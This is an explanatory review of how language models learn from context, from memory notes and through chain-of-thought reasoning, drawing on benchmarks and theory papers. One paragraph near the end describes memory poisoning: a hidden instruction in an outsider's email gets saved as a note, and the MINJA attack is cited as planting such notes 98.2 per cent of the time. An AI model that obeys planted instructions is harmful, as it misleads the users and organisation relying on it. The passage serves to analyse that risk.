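After fine-tuning on enough examples, such as 512, all 18 models scored above 0.99. In-context learning scores varied much more. With up to 32 examples, which fit in every model's context window, model families averaged from 0.59 for Meta's Llama 3 to 0.78 for Alibaba's Qwen. Given the same number of examples, fine-tuning usually beat in-context learning, and its lead grew with more examples. Three models of about 7 billion weights came close to matching fine-tuning through in-context learning alone.

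Although both methods received the same examples, fine-tuning could go over them up to 50 times, and Ghosh and colleagues then chose the best stopping point. Repeating the examples in the context made the results worse. Fine-tuning lost its advantage on related languages, which the researchers made by changing between one and five rules of the grammar. The two methods did about equally well on these, and both succeeded only on the language with a single change.

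Replacing the digits with tokens that models had barely seen in training hurt in-context learning far more than fine-tuning, even though the grammar was unchanged. In-context learning seems to depend on how familiar the tokens are, even when the pattern is new. This is worrying for anyone who relies on context to teach new material, which often has its own codes and vocabulary.

Two of the models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, have context windows of 128,000 tokens. Ghosh and colleagues gave them up to 1,536 examples, about 77,000 tokens, and measured how well they predicted new strings. As a benchmark for the best possible result, they used strings already in the context, which a model could copy. Predictions for new strings improved until they were as good as those for the repeated ones, then stopped improving. With still more examples, both got worse, although the window was at most 60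 per cent full. This decline suggests that the extra text did harm, whereas a plateau alone could have meant that the models had learned all they could from the examples.

The study tested base models with 0.5 to 13 billion weights, released between 2022 and 2024. These models had not been trained to follow instructions, and they did no reasoning before the test. Ghosh and colleagues expect larger models to learn better both from context and from fine-tuning, so fine-tuning would keep its lead, but they did not test this. Newer or larger models were not always better in their sample. Llama-2-7B learned more from context than Llama-3.1-8B, and one Mistral model with 7 billion weights did better than another with 12 billion.

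### Interference between tasks

A long context often contains several tasks. Li and colleagues found that their simplified transformer mixed up doubling and tripling. They also worked out when earlier tasks help or hurt performance on later ones.

Suppose each task is to multiply by some number w, the context contains t tasks with M examples each, and the inputs are random with mean 0 and variance 1. If the network has trained on long enough prompts, their formula for the expected squared error on the latest task reduces to

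2M Σ wₛ² / (t²(M + 1)²) + (w̄ M/(M + 1) − wₜ)²

where wₛ is the multiplier in task s, wₜ the multiplier in the latest task, and w̄ the average of them all. The first part is the random error, and the second is interference, which depends on the gap between the current rule and the average rule in the context.

Suppose the latest task is doubling. The formula gives these errors:

| Tasks in the context | 100 examples per task | 1,000 examples per task |
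|---|---|---|
| Doubling only | 0.079 | 0.008 |
| Four other sets of doubling, then doubling | 0.016 | 0.002 |
| Four sets of tripling, then doubling | 0.63 | 0.64 |

Earlier tasks of the same kind serve as extra examples and cut the error to a fifth. The error rises eightfold when the earlier tasks are of a different kind, or eightyfold with the longer context. Even with ten times as many examples, earlier tasks still multiply the error by 2.8 on average.

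The theory shows that interference is unavoidable in this simple network, but it doesn't show the same for full-size transformers, which have many layers and use softmax, allowing them to give most of their attention to the relevant examples. For these models, the practical question is whether the context contains something that identifies which examples belong to the current task.

*In-Context Learning can Perform Continual Learning Like Humans* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that labels and a good order can greatly help models learn unfamiliar material from context. The study used Markov chains, random processes in which the current state fixes the odds of each possible next state. A model reads a sequence of states and estimates those odds, scoring 1 if its estimates are exact and 0 if they are no better than treating every next state as equally likely.

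The researchers gave four open models, each with about 7 to 8 billion weights, 500 observations of a target chain. These came either in one block or in five blocks separated by observations of other chains. A label at the start of each block marked it as target or interference. The models then read up to 700 observations of another chain before the researchers tested them on the target.

After the single block, scores dropped sharply as soon as the other chain began, which is consistent with interference. Spacing the blocks largely prevented this drop. On chains with eight states, Llama 3 8B scored 0.78 at the end of spaced practice and 0.79 after 600 observations of the other chain. Gaps of 100 to 400 observations worked best. Labels improved scores under every schedule, but most of all when practice was spaced.

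People also remember more from spaced practice, hence the comparison in the title. But a model doesn't need a human-like memory to show this pattern. The label and the chain change together several times with spaced blocks but only once with one long block, so spacing may simply help the model learn that the label indicates which chain applies.

Kang and colleagues' measure of human likeness is hard to reconcile with their paper's title. They fitted a standard psychological model of memory to each system's scores and compared the parameters with values from earlier studies of people. Of the seven systems, Llama 3 retained the most and was the least human-like. Mamba, which has a fixed-size memory, was the most human-like, but its parameter for the randomness of recall was still about 16 standard deviations from the human average.

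The other three systems were tiny networks that learned the chains by updating their weights. They scored lower than the language models, but this is weak evidence about fine-tuning a language model. They had already learned less by the end of practice on the eight-state chains, when they scored between 0.52 and 0.58. The two that used standard protections against forgetting then lost only about 0.02 over the next 600 observations, so they had trouble mainly with learning the chains.

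The two studies of interference are compatible. Examples from another task can sharply reduce a model's accuracy, as Li and colleagues also found in their test on sentiment and news. But the original examples are still in the window, so clear labels and a better order can recover much of the lost accuracy. The building society could label each set of corrections with the type of document it applies to. However, Kang and colleagues' contexts were only a few thousand observations long, so their results don't show that labeling and reordering work over the hundreds of thousands of tokens that months of corrections would fill.

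### Finding, following and understanding

The assistant could give a wrong answer about the new savings account for any of three reasons. It might miss the clause on early withdrawals. It might find the clause but answer from its training data, which contains thousands of accounts with more typical terms. Or it might repeat every clause correctly but fail to work out how they apply together when a member withdraws money twice in one month. A better search tool or a shorter document could fix the first problem, and a firm instruction to rely only on the document might fix the second, but none of these would help much with the third.

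CL-bench contains examples of all three, but its error labels don't separate them. In one task, the context is a manual for software that controls a fleet of delivery drones. A user demands an urgent delivery of hazardous goods with a command that would bypass the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused, because the manual contains no such command. But the alternative it offered left out the required request for airspace and didn't specify which drone to send or where, so the response met only two of the four criteria. Its explanation mentioned a related error code, so the model had apparently read at least part of the relevant material but failed to turn it into a working procedure. If we only counted omissions, we would classify this failure as ignoring the context.

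Outside knowledge got in the way on the question about the corporation in the regulations. The context was Ontario's rules for lifts, and GPT-5.1 correctly named the Technical Standards and Safety Authority, but it failed because it supplied the name from memory when the task required evidence from the text. A direct conflict between the context and the model's training would be a better test, and the contexts that experts altered contain many such conflicts. But Dou and colleagues report scores by subject, not by whether the material was invented, altered or obscure, so the results don't show whether conflicts with training made the tasks harder.

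The other studies use simpler material and can detect fewer kinds of failure, but this makes their results easier to interpret.

| Study | Overlooking the relevant material | Answering from training instead | Failing to form a usable concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| CL-bench | Yes, but mixed with the others | Yes, but mixed with the others | Yes, but mixed with the others |
| Ghosh and colleagues | No, every example is relevant | Only indirectly, through the choice of symbols | Yes |
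| Li and colleagues | Yes, when examples of another task intrude | No | No |
| Kang and colleagues | Yes, in the drop after other chains | No, the chains are random | Yes, in the score straight after practice |

The evidence is weakest on whether models can form concepts from context. A Markov chain with eight states is a table of 64 probabilities, which a model can estimate by counting. The invented grammars are more complex, but a model can tell correct strings from incorrect ones without being able to explain the rules or use them for anything else. de Wynter (2025) cautions in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* that solving a task from examples in the prompt does not always imply learning. This lack of evidence matters because the doubts Steven Byrnes raises in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* are about whole bodies of new ideas rather than single rules.

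A more direct test would give a model only the clauses it needs, ask it to restate them, and then give it problems that require combining them. A wrong restatement would suggest that the model had failed to follow the text. If the restatement was right but the solutions were wrong, the model would have found and accepted the material but been unable to use it.

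## Carrying experience from task to task in notes and memory

When a conversation about the savings account ends, the assistant loses the account's terms and anything it learned from its first wrong answers. Memory systems save some of this as text and load it into the context of later conversations. Any improvement has to come from the saved text and from how well the model uses it.

### Where information disappears

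A memory system runs in a loop. After the model acts, the system records what happened, selects and compresses the useful parts, and retrieves them for a later request, when the model acts again. Suppose the assistant drafts the March newsletter and the editor changes "customers" to "members" in four places. She leaves a fifth "customers" unchanged because the society's currency exchange is open to non-members too.

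The editor never typed her reason for keeping the fifth "customers", so the record contains only the draft and her edits. At the selection step, her four changes are more noticeable than the one word she left alone, and compression turns them into a note, "Write 'members', not 'customers'". In April the system retrieves the note and the model follows it everywhere, including in the paragraph on currency exchange, where "customers" is the right word. When the editor corrects that too, a good system replaces the note with a more precise one, while a poor system adds a second note that contradicts the first.

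The simplest approach skips most of these steps and leaves the full history in the context window. April's request then includes March's draft and edits, so the exception is at least available to the model. With a notepad, the model rewrites its own notes at every turn, and the software puts them at the start of the next turn. Mem0, a memory program, extracts short memories and searches for those most relevant to the current step. ACE (agentic context engineering) keeps a playbook of lessons and updates it after each task.

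| Method | What the model sees next time | Where information disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | Every earlier draft, edit and result | When the window fills up, or when attention gives the relevant passage too little weight |
| Notepad | Its own latest notes | When the model writes the notes, before it knows what will matter later |
| Mem0 | The memories that best match the current step | When the software extracts the memories, and again when the search misses one |
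| ACE | The current playbook | When an edit drops a detail or turns a single case into a general rule |

A full history eventually outgrows the context window, and the usual remedy is to replace the log with a summary when that happens. Letta, a company that builds agents with long-term memory, objects that the model has to reinterpret the raw log on every forward pass until the window is full, and that the summary then loses important details without warning. Letta proposes using computing time between sessions to reorganise the notes, for example by finding contradictions or drawing one general lesson from several episodes. A review of March and April together might recover the rule about currency exchange, which neither month's notes contained.

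### The case that notes are enough

An agent's behaviour depends on both its weights and its context, so improving the context can improve the agent. Letta points out several advantages of storing lessons as text. People can read the notes, delete a mistaken one, or restore an earlier version. A customer who switches models can keep the notes, but loses any private training done on the old model's weights. Text also preserves more of the feedback. If the editor writes "too chatty for a letter about arrears", a note can keep the whole comment, while reinforcement learning often reduces feedback to a single score.

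Letta has a commercial interest in this argument, but most of these advantages are easy to confirm by editing a text file. Letta also concedes that current models tend to treat their instructions as fixed and would need training to revise them well. Developers could train for that directly by having a model write notes after a task and giving them to a fresh copy. The reward would be the copy's performance on later tasks, minus a penalty for the length of the notes. Some of the later tasks should be unrelated to the first, because the model also has to learn when to ignore its notes.

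Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, replied to Patel in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, arguing that continual learning as Patel describes it doesn't matter for the current course of AI progress. He expects someone to solve it eventually, but thinks the result will be a new type of AI rather than a refinement of today's language models. His claim differs from Letta's because he could be right about AI progress even if no memory file ever made an assistant as useful as an experienced employee. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, sided with Patel on the importance of the problem, according to Transformer.

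Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues for longer contexts. In a February 2026 interview with Patel, he described in-context learning as similar to human learning on the job, "but a little weaker and a little short term". He said a model can take in at once a million words that a person would need days or weeks to read. For example, he said a new engineer may need six months to understand a company's code, but a model can read the code into its context and start work. Amodei thought in-context learning and broad training might be enough for most of what he expects from AI, though there might be gaps. He added that Anthropic was also working on continual learning, and gave it a good chance of success within one or two years.

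Patel replied that programming is unusual because the codebase already works as an external memory. I think this is the crux of their disagreement. The files contain everything a model needs to compile a program, but the newsletter editor never wrote down her reason for keeping "customers" in one paragraph. Amodei's example shows that reading can replace months of learning where people have written the lessons down, but not how much other office work leaves such a record.

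They also disagreed about how long contexts can get. In a July 2025 interview on the Big Technology Podcast, *AI's Potential, OpenAI Rivalry, GenAI Business, Doomerism*, Amodei had said that nothing prevents a context of 100 million words, roughly what a person hears in a lifetime. He said this would fill "many of the gaps", but not all of them. He told Patel that lengthening contexts is an engineering problem that involves training on longer contexts and finding room on the chips for the keys and values. Patel objected that context windows had grown from about 2,000 to 128,000 tokens between 2020 and 2023 but had stayed in roughly the same range since. He added that users report worse results when contexts get much longer. Amodei suggested that this can happen when a developer serves a model at longer context lengths than it was trained on.

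Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* gives a much faster trend, with context lengths growing thirtyfold a year. But Claude Fable 5.2's million-token window is only about eight times the 128,000 tokens that Patel mentioned for 2023. Storing much longer contexts is also a large engineering problem. By Patel's figures for Llama 3 70B, a single conversation with a context of 100 million tokens would take up 32 terabytes, though newer designs may need much less.

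### Fifty days of notes

Notes can make a smaller context window last much longer. Suppose a model has a window of a million tokens and needs half of it for the current task, leaving 500,000 for notes. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes on each, it fills that space in 50 days. If it keeps the details in documents on disk and writes only 100 tokens per task, mostly pointers to those documents, the space lasts 500 days.

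The optimistic version of this plan assumes that a new model arrives on about the fiftieth day, inherits the notes and compresses them. The arithmetic is right, but a new model with the same size window gains only the space it frees by compressing the notes. If it halves them, it frees 250,000 tokens, enough for 25 more days. To gain another 50 days, it would have to compress the notes to almost nothing or have a larger window.

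A somewhat larger window would make the plan sustainable. If each new model halves the notes and the next 50 days add 500,000 tokens, the notes level off at a peak of a million tokens, which would fit with the task in a window of 1.5 million. But after a year, the oldest notes have been halved seven times. If each halving shrinks every note equally, 1,000 tokens become about eight, which is enough for "members, except for currency exchange" but not for the reasons behind a change in mortgage policy. In practice, a model would merge duplicates and delete obsolete notes first, so the loss need not be even. The plan therefore depends more on whether models can tell which notes will matter than on the size of the window.

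### Measuring improvement with experience

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests whether systems with fixed weights improve as they work through related tasks. It has 301 tasks in six sequences, and each sequence has a hidden structure that a system can discover only from experience. Two or three specialists reviewed each sequence.

- **Database questions:** 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews.
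- **Bug fixes:** 19 bugs from two Python projects, with a higher score for fixing them in fewer steps.
- **Radio monitoring:** 90 scans of a radio band in which transmitters fall silent for long periods and have to be remembered.
- **Patient survival:** 20 datasets on a fictional disease, from five studies that use different names and codes for their variables.
- **Poker:** 120 hands against opponents with fixed strategies, such as one who calls every bet and never bluffs.
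- **Sales forecasts:** 12 yearly forecasts for a furniture company that releases one shop's figures at a time.

In the database sequence, the system may run up to 15 exploratory queries before it answers a question. A correct answer scores 1 minus the fraction of those queries that the system used, and a wrong answer scores 0. One question is how many verified purchases there are in the electronics data. A system that has already learned that the reviews are in a table called g2_reviews, and that the column "vrf" marks verified purchases, needs one query and scores 0.93. A system starting from scratch might need three and score 0.80.

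After question 20, Asawa and colleagues change the database. They add a column of updated electronics prices but leave the old one in place, so a query that worked before still runs but returns an out-of-date answer. They also split the dates of musical instrument reviews into year and month columns, and delete 30 per cent of the original timestamps. The system then has to work out which of its old notes still hold. Their paper describes noticing the change as part of the test, but Asawa said in an August talk for Snorkel AI, *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), that the model is told about the change, which would make the test easier.

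A high score could simply mean that the model was good at databases to begin with. To separate learning from prior ability, Asawa and colleagues run every system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once with a complete reset before each task. The gain is the difference between the two average scores, and the normalised gain divides it by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

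Normalised gain is the fraction of the gap to a perfect score that experience closes. If the maximum score is 1, a system that scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it has a normalised gain of 0.15/0.60, or 0.25. A system that improves from 0.80 to 0.85 has the same normalised gain.

### Full history against memory systems

In the June 2026 paper, the best system kept its full history in the context window. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, its normalised gain averaged 25.4 per cent, against 18.2 per cent for the notepad with the same model. ACE, which ran on GPT-5.4, gained 8.6 per cent and cost the most, at $62.80 for one run through all six sequences, compared with $18.40 for full history on the same model. Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain in-context learning outperforms dedicated memory systems.

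The averages hide large differences between tasks. The next table gives each sequence's normalised gain in per cent, calculated from the raw totals that Asawa and colleagues report.

| Sequence | Full history, Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad, Sonnet 4.6 | Full history, GPT-5.4 | Notepad, GPT-5.4 | Mem0, GPT-5.4 | ACE, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database questions | 25 | 11 | 24 | 19 | 36 | 7 |
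| Bug fixes | 23 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 27 | 18 |
| Radio monitoring | 24 | 23 | 38 | 17 | 20 | 0 |
| Patient survival | 7 | 16 | −2 | −48 | −3 | 13 |
| Poker | 3 | −25 | −4 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Sales forecasts | 71 | 75 | 57 | 53 | 42 | 13 |
| **Average** | **25.4** | **18.2** | **20.1** | **7.8** | **20.2** | **8.6** |

Mem0 did as well as full history with the same model, and clearly better on the database and the bug fixes. So the conclusion that memory systems do worse than full history holds for ACE, and for the notepad with two of the three models that Asawa and colleagues tried, but not for Mem0. With the third model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad gained 9.4 per cent and full history 6.2 per cent.

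Single sequences also account for much of the notepad's deficit. With Sonnet 4.6, poker accounts for well over half of the gap between the notepad and full history. Playing each hand afresh, the model won 317 big blinds (the unit of the stakes) over the 120 hands. With its notepad it won 115, nearly two thirds less. Asawa and colleagues don't explain this case, but notes about one opponent could easily hurt the model's play against the next, and the opponent changes four times in the sequence.

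The patient survival results show why gain needs to be read together with the final score. On this sequence, the notepad with Sonnet 4.6 had the largest raw gain of all twelve systems and also the lowest final score. With experience, it improved from −1.58 to −0.78, but it would have scored 0 by predicting the study's average survival for every group.

The reported margins of error are too narrow as well. Asawa and colleagues ran nearly all systems five times with experience but only once without it, and the margins reflect only the repeated runs. Without experience, GPT-5.4 won 81 big blinds at poker in the notepad setup and 142 in the ACE setup. Some of that difference may come from the setups, but some is probably luck, which distorts the gains because they are measured against these single runs.

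The public leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page gives slightly different figures. On 25 November 2026, full history and Anthropic's Claude Code, both with Sonnet 4.6, were tied for the highest gain at 24.1 per cent. The notepad with that model was still at 18.2 per cent and ACE was at 7.7. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 had moved ahead of full history, by 22.4 to 18.9 per cent. The leaderboard had no models newer than those in the paper, so it doesn't show whether the latest models use notes better.

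In individual runs, systems neglected evidence from earlier tasks. In the sales sequence, one system received a score of 0.945, decided it had overestimated sales of a king-size bed frame in New York, and forecast about 228 a year for the next five years. After its next score, 0.936, it decided it had underestimated them and forecast growth from 321 to 580. Each time it gave the latest result too much weight and neglected several years of earlier evidence. In the survival sequence, another system dismissed 28 of the 36 patient groups because the fifteenth dataset did not contain the variables that define them. It had seen those variables in earlier studies and had relevant notes, but gave all 28 groups the same three survival rates.

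Asawa and colleagues also measured how much of each gain came on the first task after conditions changed, when a system has only older experience to use. The notepad with Sonnet 4.6 did best here, while ACE and the full history with GPT-5.4 carried almost nothing over. Claude Code and the full history with Sonnet 4.6 got more of their gains from adapting quickly once feedback arrived. A notepad may therefore preserve general lessons better than a full history, even if the full history is better for the current task.

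In his talk, Asawa offered an intuition that a model finds it harder to revise a belief after spending a lot of computation on writing it into a file. The sequences may also favour full history because they are short. The longest has 120 tasks, whereas an assistant doing ten tasks a day would do 3,650 in a year. Asawa wondered whether in-context learning would get worse over hundreds or thousands of tasks, when a full history may no longer fit in context and a system has to choose what to keep.

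### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 tests learning over a much shorter period, the time it takes to master one unfamiliar environment. The ARC Prize Foundation gives a system small interactive puzzles without instructions, and the system has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of the environments. When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent, according to the revised version of the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent in July. In September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 per cent.

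That last score comes from the foundation's Standard harness. A harness is the software around a model that passes it observations, carries out its actions and controls what stays in its context. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, so the foundation uses it to compare them. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses context-management features that OpenAI designed. The extra 37 points came from using different software around the same model.

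These results are strong evidence that a model with fixed weights can learn a skill it needs in an unfamiliar setting. They also suggest that how context is handled can make a very large difference, although two totals aren't enough to tell which feature helped. The rise from March to September came from new models, whose developers had changed the weights and perhaps trained them on similar puzzles, and not from any single model improving by playing more games.

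### Is a stored episode a skill?

In *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026) argue that memory systems store experience without turning it into skill. They compare such a system to a person who writes lessons in a diary and benefits only when she consults it, whereas someone who has absorbed a lesson can use it anywhere. They call an agent with fixed weights a "frozen novice" because it starts every session with the same underlying competence, however many notes it has collected. They cite Chi and colleagues (1981), who found that novices sorted physics problems by surface features, such as whether there was a sloping plane, while experts sorted them by principles such as the conservation of energy. Xu and colleagues argue that becoming an expert means reorganising knowledge, which collecting more solved problems doesn't do.

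They support the argument with a theorem about combining ideas. Suppose a field has k concepts, and each question requires combining two of them. The system answers correctly if it has stored an example of that very pair. Otherwise it works out an answer from the examples it retrieves and is right with probability a at most. To reach an overall accuracy of t, it must store at least

(t − a)/(1 − a) × k(k − 1)/2

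examples. If the savings account has 20 clauses, there are 190 pairs. An assistant that is right about 60 per cent of unfamiliar pairs and wants to be right about 90 per cent of all pairs needs at least 143 stored examples. With 40 clauses it needs 585. A learner that finds the underlying rule may need far fewer, because the number depends on how complex the rule is rather than on how many pairs there are.

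The theorem holds only if the assistant stays below its target on unfamiliar pairs. If it can infer the rule from a few examples, or if somebody has written the rule in the notes, then *a* reaches *t* and the required number falls to zero. Xu and colleagues accept this, and say that one can measure *a* for any task. The comparison also somewhat favors learning in the weights, because it assumes a training method well suited to the rule, and ordinary fine-tuning on a few dozen examples may not be.

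Continual Learning Bench partly supports the objection. Without its notes and history, the system falls back to its score without experience, as the image of the frozen novice suggests. The pattern of gains also fits the objection, because the largest are for sales forecasts, where the system keeps its working files from year to year and can build up a dataset and reuse its own programs. The gains are smallest for poker and patient survival, where it has to form a general picture from scattered evidence. But the rule for beating an opponent who calls every bet would fit in one line of notes. The models seem not to infer this rule or not to apply it at the right time, and storing the same hands in the weights wouldn't necessarily fix either problem. Asawa and colleagues tested no systems that update their weights, so these results don't show whether such systems would do better.

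ARC-AGI-3 is harder to reconcile with the objection. A system that masters a puzzle with unknown rules has worked out something new and used it within its context, rather than looking up a similar case in its notes. Xu and colleagues could reply that the skill disappears with the context, and the benchmark doesn't test whether a system can write down what it learned and do better later. Together, the two benchmarks show that models can acquire skills in a single session but are still poor at passing on anything subtler than facts, data and code.

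Persistent memory can also prolong an attack. If the assistant reads an outsider's email containing a hidden instruction to recommend a certain website, the damage normally ends with the conversation. But if the system saves the instruction as a note, it may affect every later newsletter. Xu and colleagues cite an attack called MINJA, which planted such instructions 98.2 per cent of the time. Even if each document had only a one in a thousand chance of planting a note, the probability of at least one planted note after 1,000 documents would be 63 per cent without checks or deletions. However, the society can find and delete a bad note far more easily than it could remove the same instruction from a model's weights.

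Xu and colleagues propose an experiment to test their main claim. An agent would work in a field for many sessions, meeting each concept only by itself, and then face questions that combine several. They would compare stored episodes, written rules, updated weights and a mixture of these, all with the same base model and compute budget. They would also test each system with the relevant note removed. The claim about performance would be refuted for that field if the systems with fixed weights consistently did as well on the new combinations as those with updated weights. Xu and colleagues have not run this comparison on a frontier model.

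## What longer reasoning can and cannot compute

Suppose five numbered cups stand in a row, and a prompt lists 1,000 swaps, such as "second and fourth". The task is to give the final order. A person would update the order after every swap, which takes 1,000 steps, each depending on the one before. A model that answers immediately has only one forward pass, which has 80 steps if its network has 80 layers.

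Each layer processes all the tokens in parallel but first needs the output of the layer below. A longer prompt therefore increases the work done in parallel at each step, but not the number of sequential steps. The same is true of a wider network, which uses longer vectors.

A chain of thought removes this fixed limit. Each token the model writes enters at the bottom layer on the next pass, so the work of 80 layers can feed into another 80. A chain of 1,000 tokens can contain 80,000 layers of sequential computation. The model can write out the order of the cups after each swap, and then it only has to apply one swap to the latest order. The written tokens are the only way back from the top of the network to the bottom, so the model has to write down whatever the later steps will need. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most 17 bits.

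### What fits in one forward pass

Eighty layers might still be enough for 1,000 swaps, because the cup problem has a shortcut. Two swaps in a row amount to a single rearrangement, so a network can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This takes 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million. But the number of layers is fixed, so a long enough list would need more rounds than the network can carry out.

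In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) studied what a transformer of fixed depth can compute in one pass as its input grows. Their main assumption is that the precision of the network's numbers grows with the logarithm of the input's length. For a million tokens, this means some multiple of 20 bits, enough to identify any position in the text. They proved that a fixed-depth circuit of threshold gates can then do the same computation. Each gate outputs 1 if enough of its inputs are 1, and the number of gates grows only polynomially, as a fixed power of the input's length. The class of problems such circuits can solve is called TC⁰.

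TC⁰ probably excludes many problems that ordinary programs solve quickly, such as solving a system of linear equations or checking whether a chain of links leads from one point in a network to another. Nobody has proved this, and Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that it is still unknown whether TC⁰ equals P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. The limit also concerns inputs that grow without bound, so a neural network may handle every input of practical size.

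*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that, in theory, a transformer with 32 layers can decide whether two points are connected in any network of up to 128 points. But the construction needs a blank token for every possible triple of points. For 128 points, that is about 2.1 million blank tokens, more than a million-token context window can hold.

Their experiments are more informative about real networks. They trained transformers on a close relative of the cup problem, with sequences of up to 1,024 rearrangements, and measured how many rearrangements each network could track before its accuracy fell below 95 per cent. According to curves fitted to the best runs, a network with 6 layers and vectors of 512 numbers can track about 23 rearrangements. Doubling the width raises this to about 30, while doubling the number of layers raises it to about 55. With 24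 layers, it reaches roughly 310. As the theory predicts, extra width is a poor substitute for the extra steps that more layers provide.

### How many written steps are enough

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that how much a model gains from reasoning steps depends on how the number of steps grows with the input length, n. The middle column of the table gives a rough idea of the scale, ignoring constant factors.

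| Growth in reasoning steps | Steps for a 1,000-token input | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Logarithmic | 10 | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| Linear | 1,000 | Anything a finite-state machine can do, such as tracking the cups |
| Quadratic | 1,000,000 | Also whether one point leads to another in a network of one-way links |
| Any polynomial | 1,000,000,000 for n³ | Exactly the problems in P, including linear equations |

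The 2023 paper left open whether a logarithmic number of steps adds power, and Merrill and Sabharwal later showed that this many steps doesn't take a transformer beyond TC⁰. A linear number of steps clearly adds power, unless the complexity classes turn out to be equal, because the model can update a written state once for each input token. A polynomial number of steps is enough to solve every problem in P, but a billion forward passes for a 1,000-token problem would cost far more than most answers are worth.

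The proofs that these numbers of steps are sufficient use a slightly idealised transformer. Its attention divides its weight equally among the best-matching tokens and ignores the rest (saturated attention). A token cannot attend to itself (strict causal masking), and each layer can rescale a chosen part of a vector instead of the whole (projected pre-norm). Precision again grows logarithmically, this time with the combined length of the input and the chain. The upper limits do not depend on the special attention, masking or rescaling.

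*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing transformers with circuits. With T reasoning steps, a transformer of fixed depth can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can, so about one written token per gate is enough. In the paper's experiments, a chain of thought greatly improved accuracy at composing permutations, repeatedly squaring a number and evaluating circuits. The improvement was largest for networks with few layers.

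These comparisons with TC⁰ depend on unproved assumptions about complexity classes. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves a separation without such assumptions. For any reasonable budget of r reasoning steps, with r at least n, some problems can be solved in r^1.01 steps but not in any fixed multiple of r steps. The same holds for any exponent above 1.

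Le and colleagues start their proof from known simulations between transformers and Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Turing machines can provably solve more problems when given more time. The simulations extend this result to reasoning steps, but only for budgets as far apart as r and r⁹ steps. To narrow the gap, they pad the input with blanks, so the same number of steps is smaller relative to the input's length. If two nearby budgets were enough for exactly the same problems, padding would extend that equality to larger and larger budgets until it contradicted the result for r and r⁹. So no fixed rate of reasoning is enough for every computable problem. The theorem doesn't show that the problems gained by each increase are ones people want to solve.

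Training a network to carry out a long computation is also harder than proving that suitable weights exist. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, trained small transformers to solve Sudokus by trying a number, following its consequences and backtracking after a contradiction. With an ordinary chain of thought, the models failed once the chain passed a certain length. Models of the same size reliably solved very hard puzzles if they periodically wrote a summary and continued from the summary alone.

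Larger models handled long chains better, but raising the precision from 16 to 32 bits made almost no difference. Sudoku is unusually well suited to summaries because the current grid and the list of untried choices contain everything needed for the next step.

### Rule 90 and Rule 30

The pairing trick for the cups works because a person can combine two swaps without knowing the order of the cups beforehand. The physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram conjectured that most processes have no shortcut. He calls a process computationally irreducible if no method can find its outcome much faster than running it step by step.

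His standard examples are cellular automata. In the simplest kind, each row is a line of 0s and 1s, and a rule computes every cell of the next row from the cell above it and that cell's two neighbours. Under Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of the two neighbours is 1. Under Rule 30, it becomes 1 if the left neighbour is 1 and the other two cells are 0, or if the left neighbour is 0 and at least one of the other two is 1. Here, both rules start from a single 1 surrounded by 0s.

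| Row | Rule 90 | Rule 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 0 1 | 1 1 1 |
| 2 | 1 0 0 0 1 | 1 1 0 0 1 |
| 3 | 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 | 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 |

Rule 90 has a shortcut. Its pattern is Pascal's triangle, in which every number is the sum of the two above it, with each odd number replaced by 1 and each even number by 0. The cell x places to the right of the centre in row t is therefore

C(t, (t + x)/2) mod 2

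where C(t, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from t, and the cell is 0 if t + x is odd. C(t, k) is odd exactly when every 1 in the binary form of k is matched by a 1 in the same place in t.

For the cell 40 places right of the centre in row 1,000, k is 520. In binary, 1,000 is 1111101000 and 520 is 1000001000. Both 1s in 520 are in positions where 1,000 also has a 1, so the cell is 1. This takes ten digit comparisons, whereas filling in every row up to the thousandth would take about a million cell updates.

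Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for the centre column of Rule 30, which begins 1, 1, 0, 1 and looks random, or proved that no shortcut exists. Wolfram offered a prize in 2019 for settling the question.

He also argues that irreducible systems always contain some predictable parts. For example, every row of Rule 30 begins and ends with a 1, so we can know the outermost cells of the billionth row without computing the rows before it. Similarly, a physicist can predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (Zwirn, 2013) cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who grouped cells together and found predictable large-scale properties in some automata that look irreducible. Grouping cells loses the fine detail, and even this coarser prediction seems impossible for Rule 30.

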